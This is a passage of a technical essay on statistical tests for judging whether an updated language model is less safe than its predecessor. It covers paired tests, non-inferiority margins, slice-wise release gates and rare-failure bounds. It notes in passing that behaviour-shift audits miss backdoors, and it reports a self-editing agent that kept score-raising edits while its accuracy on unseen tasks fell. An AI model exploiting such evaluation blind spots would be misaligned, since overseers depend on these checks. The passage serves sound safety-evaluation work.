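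A bell curve suits d_i when many cases change slightly, but a safety regression may consist of a few large jumps among hundreds of cases that barely change. Fitting a bell curve to that pattern would shrink the estimates of the large jumps too much and exaggerate some of the small changes. A model that lets most cases barely change and a few change a lot would fit better.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

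Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide free software for fitting hierarchical models to AI test results. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average across all questions would be about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two rates.

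The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, also analysed GAIA, a test of AI agents, with only ten repeats per task. It reports that success rates were bimodal, clustering around two values, and that a beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort fitted the results better than a plain binomial one. This supports letting p vary from case to case, though the results are for agents' success at tasks, not refusals.

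In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be risky in a safety comparison. Suppose two versions each give three safe answers to a case. With a uniform prior, the interval for the rate of unsafe answers runs from 0% to 53% for both versions. They would count as equivalent, although either could be unsafe half the time.

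*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when a test has enough answers. In nine trials, this cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% with little effect on the overall scores. The method stops less readily when the measured rate falls below 1%, because stopping early could miss rare events. Many safety tests fall in that range if the rate is the share of unsafe answers. All nine trials had higher rates, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

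The US standards agency NIST also recommends considering statistical models of this kind. Its February 2026 *New Report* describes how they separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one set than on the other. A safety evaluator could use the same breakdown to find the categories where chance flips are most likely.

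Pooling can also be too broad. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings and assumes that every prompt in a group has the same chance of success. This makes each estimate more precise, but it would hide a regression on one wording of a request, and the *OpenSafeIntent* results suggest that wording can change the verdict.

None of these applications estimates how much each case changed between two versions of a language model, so an evaluator who builds a statistical model to do this has to check it first. A simple check is to give the statistical model two batches of answers from the old version, labelled as if they came from different versions. Any case it then flags as very likely worse is a false alarm. The same check works for the Reliable Change Index.

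## How do paired tests judge the version as a whole?

An evaluator who can't tell which cases got worse may still be able to tell whether the new version got worse overall. Because both versions answer the same cases, the evaluator can use a *paired comparison*, which measures the difference between the versions on each case and combines the results. This needs far fewer answers per case than testing every case separately, but improvements on some cases can cancel out regressions on others.

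### McNemar's test

The statistician McNemar published the usual test for this in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it to check whether a compressed or sped-up language model is less accurate than the original. It works the same way for safety verdicts. Suppose 1,000 cases give these results:

| | New version: safe | New version: unsafe | Total |
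|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: safe | 930 | 30 | 960 |
| Old version: unsafe | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate rose from 4.0% to 5.8%. The 958 cases with the same verdict under both versions add equally to both rates, so the whole difference comes from the 42 flips. If the update made no overall difference, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of at least 30 heads in 42 tosses:

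p = [C(42, 30) + C(42, 31) + … + C(42, 42)] / 2⁴² = 0.004

This is strong evidence that the new version is less safe on average. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 40 in 1,000 with 58 in 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.03.

Now suppose 25 cases flip from safe to unsafe and 25 flip from unsafe to safe. The chance of at least 25 heads in 50 tosses is 0.56, so the test shows no sign of a change, although 50 cases flipped. McNemar's test measures only net change, so it gives this result whether the flips are sampling noise or genuine reversals. To judge the number of flips, the evaluator has to compare it with the same-version baseline.

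Churn also makes a net change harder to detect. With 90 flips against 72, the net rise is still 18 cases, but the p-value goes up to 0.09. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the number of cases needed is roughly

N ≈ 6.18 × (share of cases that flip) / (net change)²

If 4% of cases flip, detecting a one-point rise in the unsafe rate takes about 2,500 cases.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B with part of its calculation stored in fewer bits. Accuracy across several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. They report that the method can detect drops as small as 0.3 points. They use such results to respond to the argument by Dutta and colleagues that damage from compression doesn't show up in accuracy and that evaluators should count flips. In their view, Dutta's team dismissed accuracy differences of up to two points as negligible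 without testing them, and overlooked that flips also occur without compression.

Both criticisms are fair, but flip counts still add information. No test of net change could flag Dutta's 8-bit copy of Yi 6B, because its gains and losses cancelled out exactly.

Because stable cases don't affect the result, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU-Pro by almost half this way and kept most of the questions that did flip. Removing such cases is riskier in a safety test, because the requests a model refuses most firmly are the least likely to flip and may be the ones where a flip does the most harm.

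### Error bars for the difference

A p-value doesn't give the size of the change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the average difference with a *paired standard error*. Let d_i be the new version's unsafe score on case i minus the old version's, and let d̄ be the average over n cases. Then

SE = √[ Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

In the first example, d_i is +1 for 30 cases, −1 for 12 and 0 for the rest. The standard error is 0.65 points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from 0.5 to 3.1 points. Without pairing, the interval would run from −0.1 to 3.7 points and include zero. Unlike McNemar's test, the formula also works with fractions, such as 3 unsafe answers out of 10.

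Pairing helps because the same cases tend to be hard for both versions. If the two sets of scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to their correlation. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller puts the reduction at one-third, but the paper's formula gives one-half. The example's estimate of 969 questions to detect a three-point difference should therefore be about 727.

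All of these calculations treat the cases as independent, which they often aren't. A safety test may contain several wordings of one request, and an update that breaks one wording may well break the others. Miller's *clustered standard error* adds up the deviations within each group of related cases before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_groups ( Σ_cases in group (d_i − d̄) )² ]

The error grows when the cases in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up. If the cases vary independently, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to what the ordinary formula gives.

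Suppose the 42 flips in the first example came from only seven requests, each in six wordings, and that five requests got worse and two got better. Accounting for this grouping raises the standard error from 0.65 to about 1.6 points, and the interval then includes zero. Counting each request once gives five flips against two, for a p-value of 0.23. The 42 flips are therefore weaker evidence about the version as a whole than they first seemed.

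Miller measured the size of this correction on single scores from Anthropic models. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

Developers who compare several versions also have to correct for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was falsely significant in 19% of the simulations, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to about 4%. In a real comparison of six small open-weight models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly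 before correction and three did afterwards.

### How much does it help to average several answers?

In Wang's split, *question noise* comes from the choice of cases and *answer noise* from resampling the answers. Their variances add up:

total variance = question variance + answer variance / K

where K is the number of answers per case from each version. More answers reduce only the second part. More cases reduce both.

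Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

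Pairing and averaging work much better together than separately. Pairing removes most of the question noise, because the same problems are hard for both models, leaving mostly answer noise, which averaging reduces.

Averaging several answers per question helps most when the two models are closely related. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model. The standard error from the choice of questions was about one-sixth of that from random variation in the answers. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive checkpoints of each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Wang estimates that 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its one-answer value. On MATH500, with less closely related models, unlimited averaging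 would typically cut the total standard error by somewhat more than half.

If the update was small, comparing the old and new versions of a model is probably more like the SWE-bench example than the MATH500 one. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't correct for groups of related questions. On a safety test where both versions nearly always refuse, there may be little answer noise to remove.

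Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce that variance. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

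Evaluators who measure question noise themselves can overestimate it if they sample only a few answers per question. An average of five answers still contains some answer noise, which makes the cases look more different than they are. In a check on MATH500, Wang found that ignoring this made the estimated question variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Subtracting the leftover answer noise removed most of the error.

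### When the claim concerns exactly these cases

Whether the error bar should include question noise depends on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim beyond the questions tested. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But as Wang points out, this is weak evidence of which would do better on another 100 questions, where either score could easily change by five.

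Wang argues that for most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability, so the analysis has to account for question noise. The exceptions are fixed lists that matter in themselves, such as a driving-theory test whose questions are all public. Safety testing has more of these lists than most fields. A company may keep a list of failures it has promised to fix, or a regulator may name particular scenarios. To support a claim that the new version is no worse on such a list, the analysis only has to account for answer noise.

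The same-version baseline supplies the answer noise. If each version gives one answer per case, the answer variance equals the average rate at which the versions disagree with themselves. In the earlier example, two versions disagreed with each other on 6% of cases and with themselves on 4.3%. Assume the net change is close to zero. The remaining 1.7% is then the question variance, and for 1,000 cases the standard errors are:

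| Answers per case from each version | Claim about similar cases in general | Claim about these 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 points | 0.66 points |
| 10 | 0.46 points | 0.21 points |
| 100 | 0.42 points | 0.07 points |

Going from 10 answers to 100 hardly improves the general claim but makes the narrow one about three times as precise.

Miller's formulas assume that the cases are drawn at random from an unlimited pool of possible questions. People who build safety tests usually write or select the prompts by hand, often choosing ones they expect to cause trouble. The error bar on the overall result then covers other prompts the same people might have chosen, but not what ordinary users send.

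### Comparing whole distributions

An update can change how severe the unsafe answers are without changing how many there are. If some mildly offensive answers become harmless while others become vicious, the average score may stay the same. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that compares the full range of scores. It extends the betting method described earlier:

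- Both versions answer a prompt, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
- A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score s into a number φ(s) between −½ and ½. Its aim is to make the two versions' numbers as different as possible.
- After each prompt, the evaluator multiplies the imaginary money by [1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε.
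- If the money reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator concludes that behaviour has shifted by more than the tolerance ε.

The test measures a shift as the largest gap between the two versions' average φ that any permitted network could produce. Dividing by e^ε shrinks the money slightly each round, so a shift within the tolerance ε can't make it grow on average, and the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. If the shift is larger than ε, the test will eventually detect it, provided the network learns to tell the scores apart well enough.

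Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved each one at ten stages. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even at the Llama 3 stages closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself under different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

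They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of mostly unrelated tasks to see whether its toxicity changed as a side effect. For the strictest tolerance, ε, they used 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only Llama's sampling settings. At that tolerance the test detected all five fine-tuned models. One of them, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. Deriving ε from a change that everyone accepts as harmless is sensible, since its value has no obvious meaning by itself.

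A positive result doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. In another experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a model that translates much better, with only about 100 examples. A positive result also doesn't identify the prompts on which the model's behavior changed. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as *backdoors*, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger.

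Because φ lies between −½ and ½, changing one prompt in 1,000 from harmless to as toxic as possible shifts the average by less than 0.001. Three such prompts would shift it by less than 0.003, which is within the tolerance of 0.0038, so the test is designed not to flag them.

The test also misses swaps between cases, even with zero tolerance. If 25 cases go from a score of 0 to 1 and another 25 go from 1 to 0, the overall distribution is unchanged. With simple safe/unsafe labels, the test compares only the two unsafe rates, so it misses these swaps as McNemar's test does.

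### Are slices the right unit?

Testing groups of related cases is a natural compromise if single cases are too noisy and averages hide too much. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued for this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* after studying five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. The models classified online comments and software discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. These models are obsolete, but the results are still instructive.

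On average, 10.9% of classifications went from right to wrong when one model replaced another. In 88% of the comparisons where accuracy improved, the new model still got at least one example wrong that the old one had got right. Ma and colleagues conclude that treating each example as a regression test, as software engineers do, would produce an unmanageable number of failures. They propose testing each *slice*, a group of related examples, and raising an alarm only when its score changes by more than a threshold.

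The regressions in the software discussions clustered in the toxic ones, which made up 42.5% of the dataset but 90% of the regressions. Severe cases were 54% of the toxic discussions and 67% of the regressions among them. The counts behind these percentages are small, since the dataset has only 74 toxic discussions.

Noise explains only some of the regressions. Ma and colleagues ran each example 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and found that 64% of the regressions occurred where the model gave the same answer every time. Examples where its answers varied were still more likely to flip between versions, but checking only those examples would have missed most of the regressions.

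Testing slices separately can reveal changes that a test of the whole version misses. Suppose the 25 flips in each direction split into 14 against 2 among medical questions and 11 against 23 among the rest. McNemar's test on the medical slice gives a p-value of 0.002, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for ten slices, provided the evaluator defined the slices before seeing the results.

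Pooling cases also reduces the number of answers needed per case. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.05 to 0.20 on one case takes about 70 answers from each version. If the rate rises by that much on all 20 cases in a slice, about four answers per case from each version are enough to show that the slice got worse.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of which cases to group together when testing AI agents that fix software bugs. It divides the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into slices of 5 to 19 tasks. It looks for groups where the old version nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and where it worked in a similar way, such as spending a similar share of its steps on testing. It then runs the new version on a few tasks from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them than the old one.

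The slices were uniform. On average, more than 97% of the tasks in a slice had the same result under the old version, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. Muse and colleagues then tested the ranking on four changes:

| Change | Tasks solved | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
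| First prompt change | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Each ranking scored higher the earlier it placed the slices that had worsened. With one task run per slice, CASPER beat a random order by 8% to 34%. With up to four tasks per slice, the gain reached 49%, but half of the slices have no more than five to eight tasks, so running three or four of them already shows much of the slice's full result.

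A bigger problem is that Muse and colleagues use one result per task and count a slice as regressed if its failure rate rises at all. If two runs of the same system disagreed on 5% of tasks, about 18% of ten-task slices would count as regressed with no change to the system. That is more than the 13% they found for the Claude update. Building slices from the old version's results adds to the problem, because a slice where the old version solved every task can only stay the same or decline. CASPER, which nobody has yet tried on safety, may still be useful for deciding what to test first, but its regressed slices need repeated runs before anyone treats them as real.

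Like any average, a slice's unsafe rate can also hide a large change in a single case. For example, a slice might contain 20 dangerous requests, 19 of which have an unsafe probability of 0.05 under both versions, while the update moves the last one from 0 to 1. The slice's unsafe rate rises from 4.75% to 9.75%. With four answers per case, that means about four unsafe answers out of 80 before the update and eight afterwards. This difference is not significant, even though the request that got worse went from 0 unsafe answers out of 4 to 4 out of 4. If another request in the slice improved by the same amount, the slice's rate would not change.

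A slice test is therefore suited to detecting changes that many related cases share. It would not protect a request where a single failure could be catastrophic, even if it required that no slice get worse by more than a set margin. Such a request needs its own test, with enough answers from both versions to judge it alone.

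## What would show that the new version is no less safe?

Finding no significant regression is weak evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one, because a small test often misses a real regression. Suppose a test has 100 cases, and an update turns three of them from always safe to always unsafe and changes nothing else. The unsafe rate has risen by three percentage points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of (1/2)³ = 0.125, which is not significant, and repeating the test would give the same result every time. With 1,000 cases and 30 such changes, the same rise would give a p-value of about one in a billion.

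The less a developer tests, the less likely they are to detect a regression. Showing that the new version is no less safe therefore requires a test that is harder to pass with less data.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Drug regulators use such a test when a company wants to show that a new treatment is not materially worse than an existing one. A *non-inferiority test* starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a chosen *margin* M, and the evaluator has to find evidence against that. If p is the old version's unsafe rate and q the new one's:

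- Starting assumption: q − p ≥ M
- Claim to establish: q − p < M

The evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval for q − p and claims that the new version is no less safe only if the whole interval lies below M. This limits the chance of a false claim to 2.5%, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

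In the earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 15 cases flipped in each direction. The estimated change is zero and the paired standard error is √30 / 1,000, or 0.55 points, so the interval runs from −1.1 to +1.1 points. The new version passes if the margin is 2 points but fails if it is 1 point, even though the two versions had identical scores.

The table compares this result with three others, using a margin of 2 points.

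| Cases | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | 95% interval for the rise (points) | Significant regression? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | −1.1 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 6 | 3 | −1.4 to 4.4 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 12 | 0.5 to 3.1 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 75 | 35 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

In the 200-case test, a developer could truthfully report no significant regression, although the unsafe rate may have risen by more than four points. In the 5,000-case test, the new version is worse, but by less than the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a result like this as an example in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). A "non-inferior" version can therefore still be worse, so developers should publish the interval along with the verdict.

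Failing the test does not prove harm either. Sunkavalli ran equivalence tests, which have to rule out a large change in either direction, on the five updates of essay-grading models, and none passed. For four of them, the interval for the change in the grader's agreement score excluded zero, so agreement had really changed. For the fifth, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, which doesn't show whether agreement changed.

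### Who should choose the margin?

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, and it can't be derived statistically. A margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 20,000 extra unsafe answers per million requests of the kind tested. That might be tolerable for mildly rude jokes but not for advice on suicide methods, so each harm category needs its own margin.

Narrow margins are expensive. For an 80% chance of passing when both versions have an unsafe rate p, the earlier formula for the number of answers per version becomes

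n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / M²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)². The table assumes that both versions answer 1% of requests unsafely and makes no use of pairing.

| Margin | Extra unsafe answers allowed per million | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20,000 | 390 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 points | 5,000 | 6,200 |
| 0.1 points | 1,000 | 155,000 |

Whoever pays for the test therefore has a reason to prefer a wide margin. The EMA warns companies not to choose an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size can meet it. It says they should instead admit that they can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. It also wants companies to set the margin before the trial, justify it by its effect on patients, and consult outside experts or patient representatives where there is little evidence.

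The FDA distinguishes between a margin that shows only that a new drug works at all and a stricter one that shows it keeps enough of the existing drug's benefit. In comments on the 2010 draft of the FDA's guidance, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European pharmaceutical industry, called the stricter choice "subjective" and argued that the looser margin should be enough. The FDA kept the stricter margin as the usual choice. For a language model, the looser standard would be like showing only that the new version is safer than one with no safety training.

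Developers may also want to widen the margin because the new model costs less to run. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests for models that are cheaper or simpler than the ones they replace, with a margin based on knowledge of the field. The EMA does not let companies use expected advantages elsewhere to justify a wider margin. Regulators weigh those advantages later, once the company has demonstrated them. If AI developers also set the margin first and weighed savings afterwards, they would have to state openly how much safety they were giving up for a cheaper model.

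A developer shouldn't set the margin alone, since it gains from a wide one. A regulator, customer or independent safety board could set or approve it before anyone sees the results.

### When a poor test makes versions look alike

Careless measurement can help a new version pass a non-inferiority test. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity*. A safety test has little assay sensitivity if every version refuses all the prompts, or if the grader misses many unsafe answers.

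If a grader has sensitivity s and specificity c, the measured rise in the rate of unsafe answers is on average (s + c − 1) times the true rise. With a grader that catches 55% of unsafe answers and correctly passes 99% of safe ones, a true rise of 3 points appears as about 1.6 points. A large enough test with a margin of 2 points would then show the new version to be non-inferior, even though the true rise exceeds the margin.

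Some drug trials check for this by including a placebo group. Evaluators could similarly add a third version that they know is less safe, such as a copy fine-tuned to refuse less often. If the test can't distinguish that copy from the old version, a pass is little evidence that the new version is no less safe.

### Requiring every slice to pass

A new version can pass an overall test and still be less safe in one category. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) therefore requires the new version to pass a separate non-inferiority test on every category, or slice. If it fails any of them, the old version stays in service.

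If the new version must pass the test on every slice to be released, the tests need no Bonferroni correction. A version that is worse than the margin allows on even one slice can be released only if it wrongly passes the test on that slice. With a 5% error rate per test, the chance of that is at most 5%, whatever happens on the other slices.

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that releases a version unless some slice shows significant harm. They simulated 512 paired scores per slice and set the margin at 0.02. One slice got worse by 0.022, just beyond the margin, and the others improved. The table shows how often each rule released this harmful version.

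| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measured drop larger than the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant harm found | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-significant-harm rule did worse with more slices because it used a Bonferroni correction, which made harm harder to detect on each slice. The 99.7% figure also reflects a harm chosen to be only slightly larger than the margin. But in a separate calculation with noisier data, a version with a true drop of four times the margin still passed the no-significant-harm rule 56% of the time. It passed a non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

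The stricter rule also rejects many good versions. Here is how often it accepted a version that had improved slightly on every slice:

| Scores per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 32 slices of 512 scores each, the rule rejected about three in four good versions. Avoiding that took four times as much data, or more than 65,000 scores in total.

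Zhang and colleagues also tried the rule on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points and about 36 test images per digit. The rule kept the old network in all ten runs, including five in which the proposed replacements were slightly more accurate on average. They calculate that shrinking the error allowance to 3 points would take about 6,700 images per digit, but their formula is cautious and does not account for how rarely two versions disagree. If the versions disagreed on 5% of images, the paired standard error would give a one-sided allowance of 3 points with roughly 150 images per digit. The paper has no results for language models.

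Falling back to the old version avoids a new regression but keeps the old version's faults. If the update fixes a dangerous failure, rejecting it may do more harm than accepting a small regression elsewhere. Falling back also requires the old version to still be available, which a customer of a hosted service can't guarantee.

After a failed test, the developer can't simply adjust the model and test it again on the same data. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 slightly harmful candidates and released any that passed, at least one was released 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

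### Small losses that add up

Safety can decline slowly even when every update passes a sound test. If the margin is slightly more than 1 point, ten updates that each lose 1 point could all pass and leave the last version 10 points worse than the original. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Comparing every new version with the same fixed reference version, as well as with its predecessor, helps protect against it.

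Accepting every apparent improvement causes a related problem. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this on ordinary classifiers, not language models. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better were no better, or were worse, on fresh data. Sunaryono's gate tests each update on data not used to choose it, and accepts the update only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a margin. The gate cut the share to between 0% and 1.7%.

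*PACE* (2026) reports on an agent, built on a small Qwen model, that edited itself and kept every change that seemed to raise its score. It accepted about 15 edits, and its accuracy on unseen tasks drifted below its starting level.

### How release gates perform

A *release gate* is a rule for deciding whether a new version may go into service. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points lower than the old one's. Under its stricter settings, the gate blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to human review if the probability is between 40% and 80%, and otherwise releases it.

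Zeloni and colleagues compared the gate with a simple rule that releases a version unless its measured pass rate falls by more than 3 points. They simulated the results, setting a regressed version's true pass rate 5 points lower.

| | Cases | Simple rule | AGO gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressed version released | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| Regressed version released | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Unchanged version held back | 20 | 40.3% | 48.6% |
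| Unchanged version held back | 200 | 17.9% | 23.8% |

The AGO gate missed fewer regressions but raised more false alarms. With a looser review threshold of 50%, it was sometimes no better than the simple rule at stopping regressions.

The gate misses so many regressions because it releases a version even when the estimated probability of a regression is 39%. A non-inferiority test with the same 3-point margin and a 5% error rate would release only about 1% of the regressed versions at 200 cases, but it would also hold back about 78% of the unchanged ones. No threshold can avoid this trade-off with so few cases. A paired analysis would help, since AGO treats the two versions' results as independent.

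Adding tests helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) considers a hypothetical developer choosing among 1,000 flawed models and 10 good ones. Each test passes a flawed model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. The developer wants 99% of the models that pass every test to be good.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models kept |
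|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The correlation here is between the hidden scores that determine whether a model passes each test. When it is high, the other tests will probably miss a flaw that one test misses, so another set of similar harmful prompts adds little evidence. The number of tests needed is large partly because good models are so rare in this example. If half the candidates were good, four independent tests would be enough.

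In Zhang's simulations, correlation had the opposite effect on good versions. When all 32 slices shared the same random variation, the share of good versions accepted rose from 24% to 96%, because a version that was lucky on one slice was lucky on all of them. The limit on harmful releases still held because each slice had to pass its own test. Pollanen's tests, by contrast, all check for the same flaw, so they protect users only if at least one catches it when the others miss it.

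Some gates have no statistical basis for their thresholds. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give an example for a coding assistant that requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, 100% of outputs to have the right format, and no security violations. They tried their approach with 25 prompts in three categories, running each prompt three to five times on several Claude models, and acknowledge relying on "intuitive thresholds". If a category has eight prompts with five runs each, finding no violations in the 40 answers is still consistent with an average violation rate of 7%. A model that gets the format right 99% of the time would fail the 100% requirement in a third of such tests.

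### Labelling fewer answers

Human labels can cost more than the model's answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number needed when models choose from a fixed set of labels. As in McNemar's test, only disagreements can affect the difference in accuracy, so people need to check only those. Versions that disagree on 1% of inputs can't differ in accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. This let Balachandran clear 56% of harmless updates without any human labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labelled at random.

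The guarantee doesn't extend to open-ended answers that a judge has to grade. Two chatbot refusals rarely use exactly the same words, so almost every case would count as a disagreement. In *Optimal Labelling Designs*, Zhou and colleagues therefore treat every prompt as a possible difference and use an automatic grader to choose which ones people should label. In their hardest simulation, with 3,000 prompts and a margin of 5 points, the method needed 1,535 human labels with an 84% accurate grader and 518 with a 99.9% accurate one. But the method treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so its result doesn't cover what the versions might answer if the evaluator asked again.

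### Rare failures

After n safe answers and no unsafe ones, the 95% upper limit on a case's unsafe probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 answers, a limit of 1 in 1,000 about 3,000, and a limit of 1 in a million about 3 million.

Comparing two low rates takes far more. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 unsafe answers in 1,000, with a 5% two-sided false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, each version needs

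n ≈ 7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 answers

If the old version almost always handles a case safely, the evaluator can test only the new version. The unsafe probability can't rise by more than the new version's unsafe probability, so if 300 safe answers show that the new probability is below 1%, any rise is below 1 percentage point. This test wouldn't detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 50 in 10,000, so the evaluator has to decide whether the 1% ceiling is low enough for that request.

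A rule that allows no failures can reject a version that is well under the ceiling. A version with an unsafe probability of 0.1% has a 26% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer in 300. An evaluator can instead plan to collect 473 answers and allow one failure. This supports the same 1% limit, and the version above would pass 92% of the time. The evaluator must choose the plan in advance.

Grading errors matter more at these low rates, so people need to read every flagged answer. If the grader catches only 90% of unsafe answers, finding no failures in 300 answers gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.1% instead of 1.0%.

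### Which promises about single cases are testable?

The rule that every slice must pass also works when each slice is a single case. If every case on a list passes its own test, an evaluator can promise that every case is below a ceiling without correcting for the list's length.

| Promise, at 95% confidence | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| One case is unsafe less than 5% of the time | 59, none unsafe |
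| One case is unsafe less than 1% of the time | 473, at most one unsafe |
| Each of 50 cases is unsafe less than 1% of the time | 23,650, at most one unsafe per case |
| One case is unsafe less than 0.1% of the time | 3,000, none unsafe |
| One case has not risen from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | About 47,000 across both versions |
| Each of 1,000 cases is unsafe less than 1% of the time | 300,000, none unsafe |
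| No case has become any less safe | No number is enough |

For a short list of critical cases, it is realistic to test whether each one's probability of an unsafe response is below 1%. If that probability is actually 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 cases, all 50 will pass about 95% of the time. Testing all 50 takes about half as much work as checking a single case for a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

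The same ceiling is much harder to demonstrate on 1,000 cases. With 300 answers per case and an unsafe probability of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator should expect about 30 unsafe answers in total, so the version would almost certainly fail. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an average unsafe probability of about 1 in 3 million. For most cases, a non-inferiority test on each slice is more practical, although individual cases could still get worse.

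## How well supported are published comparisons of successive versions?

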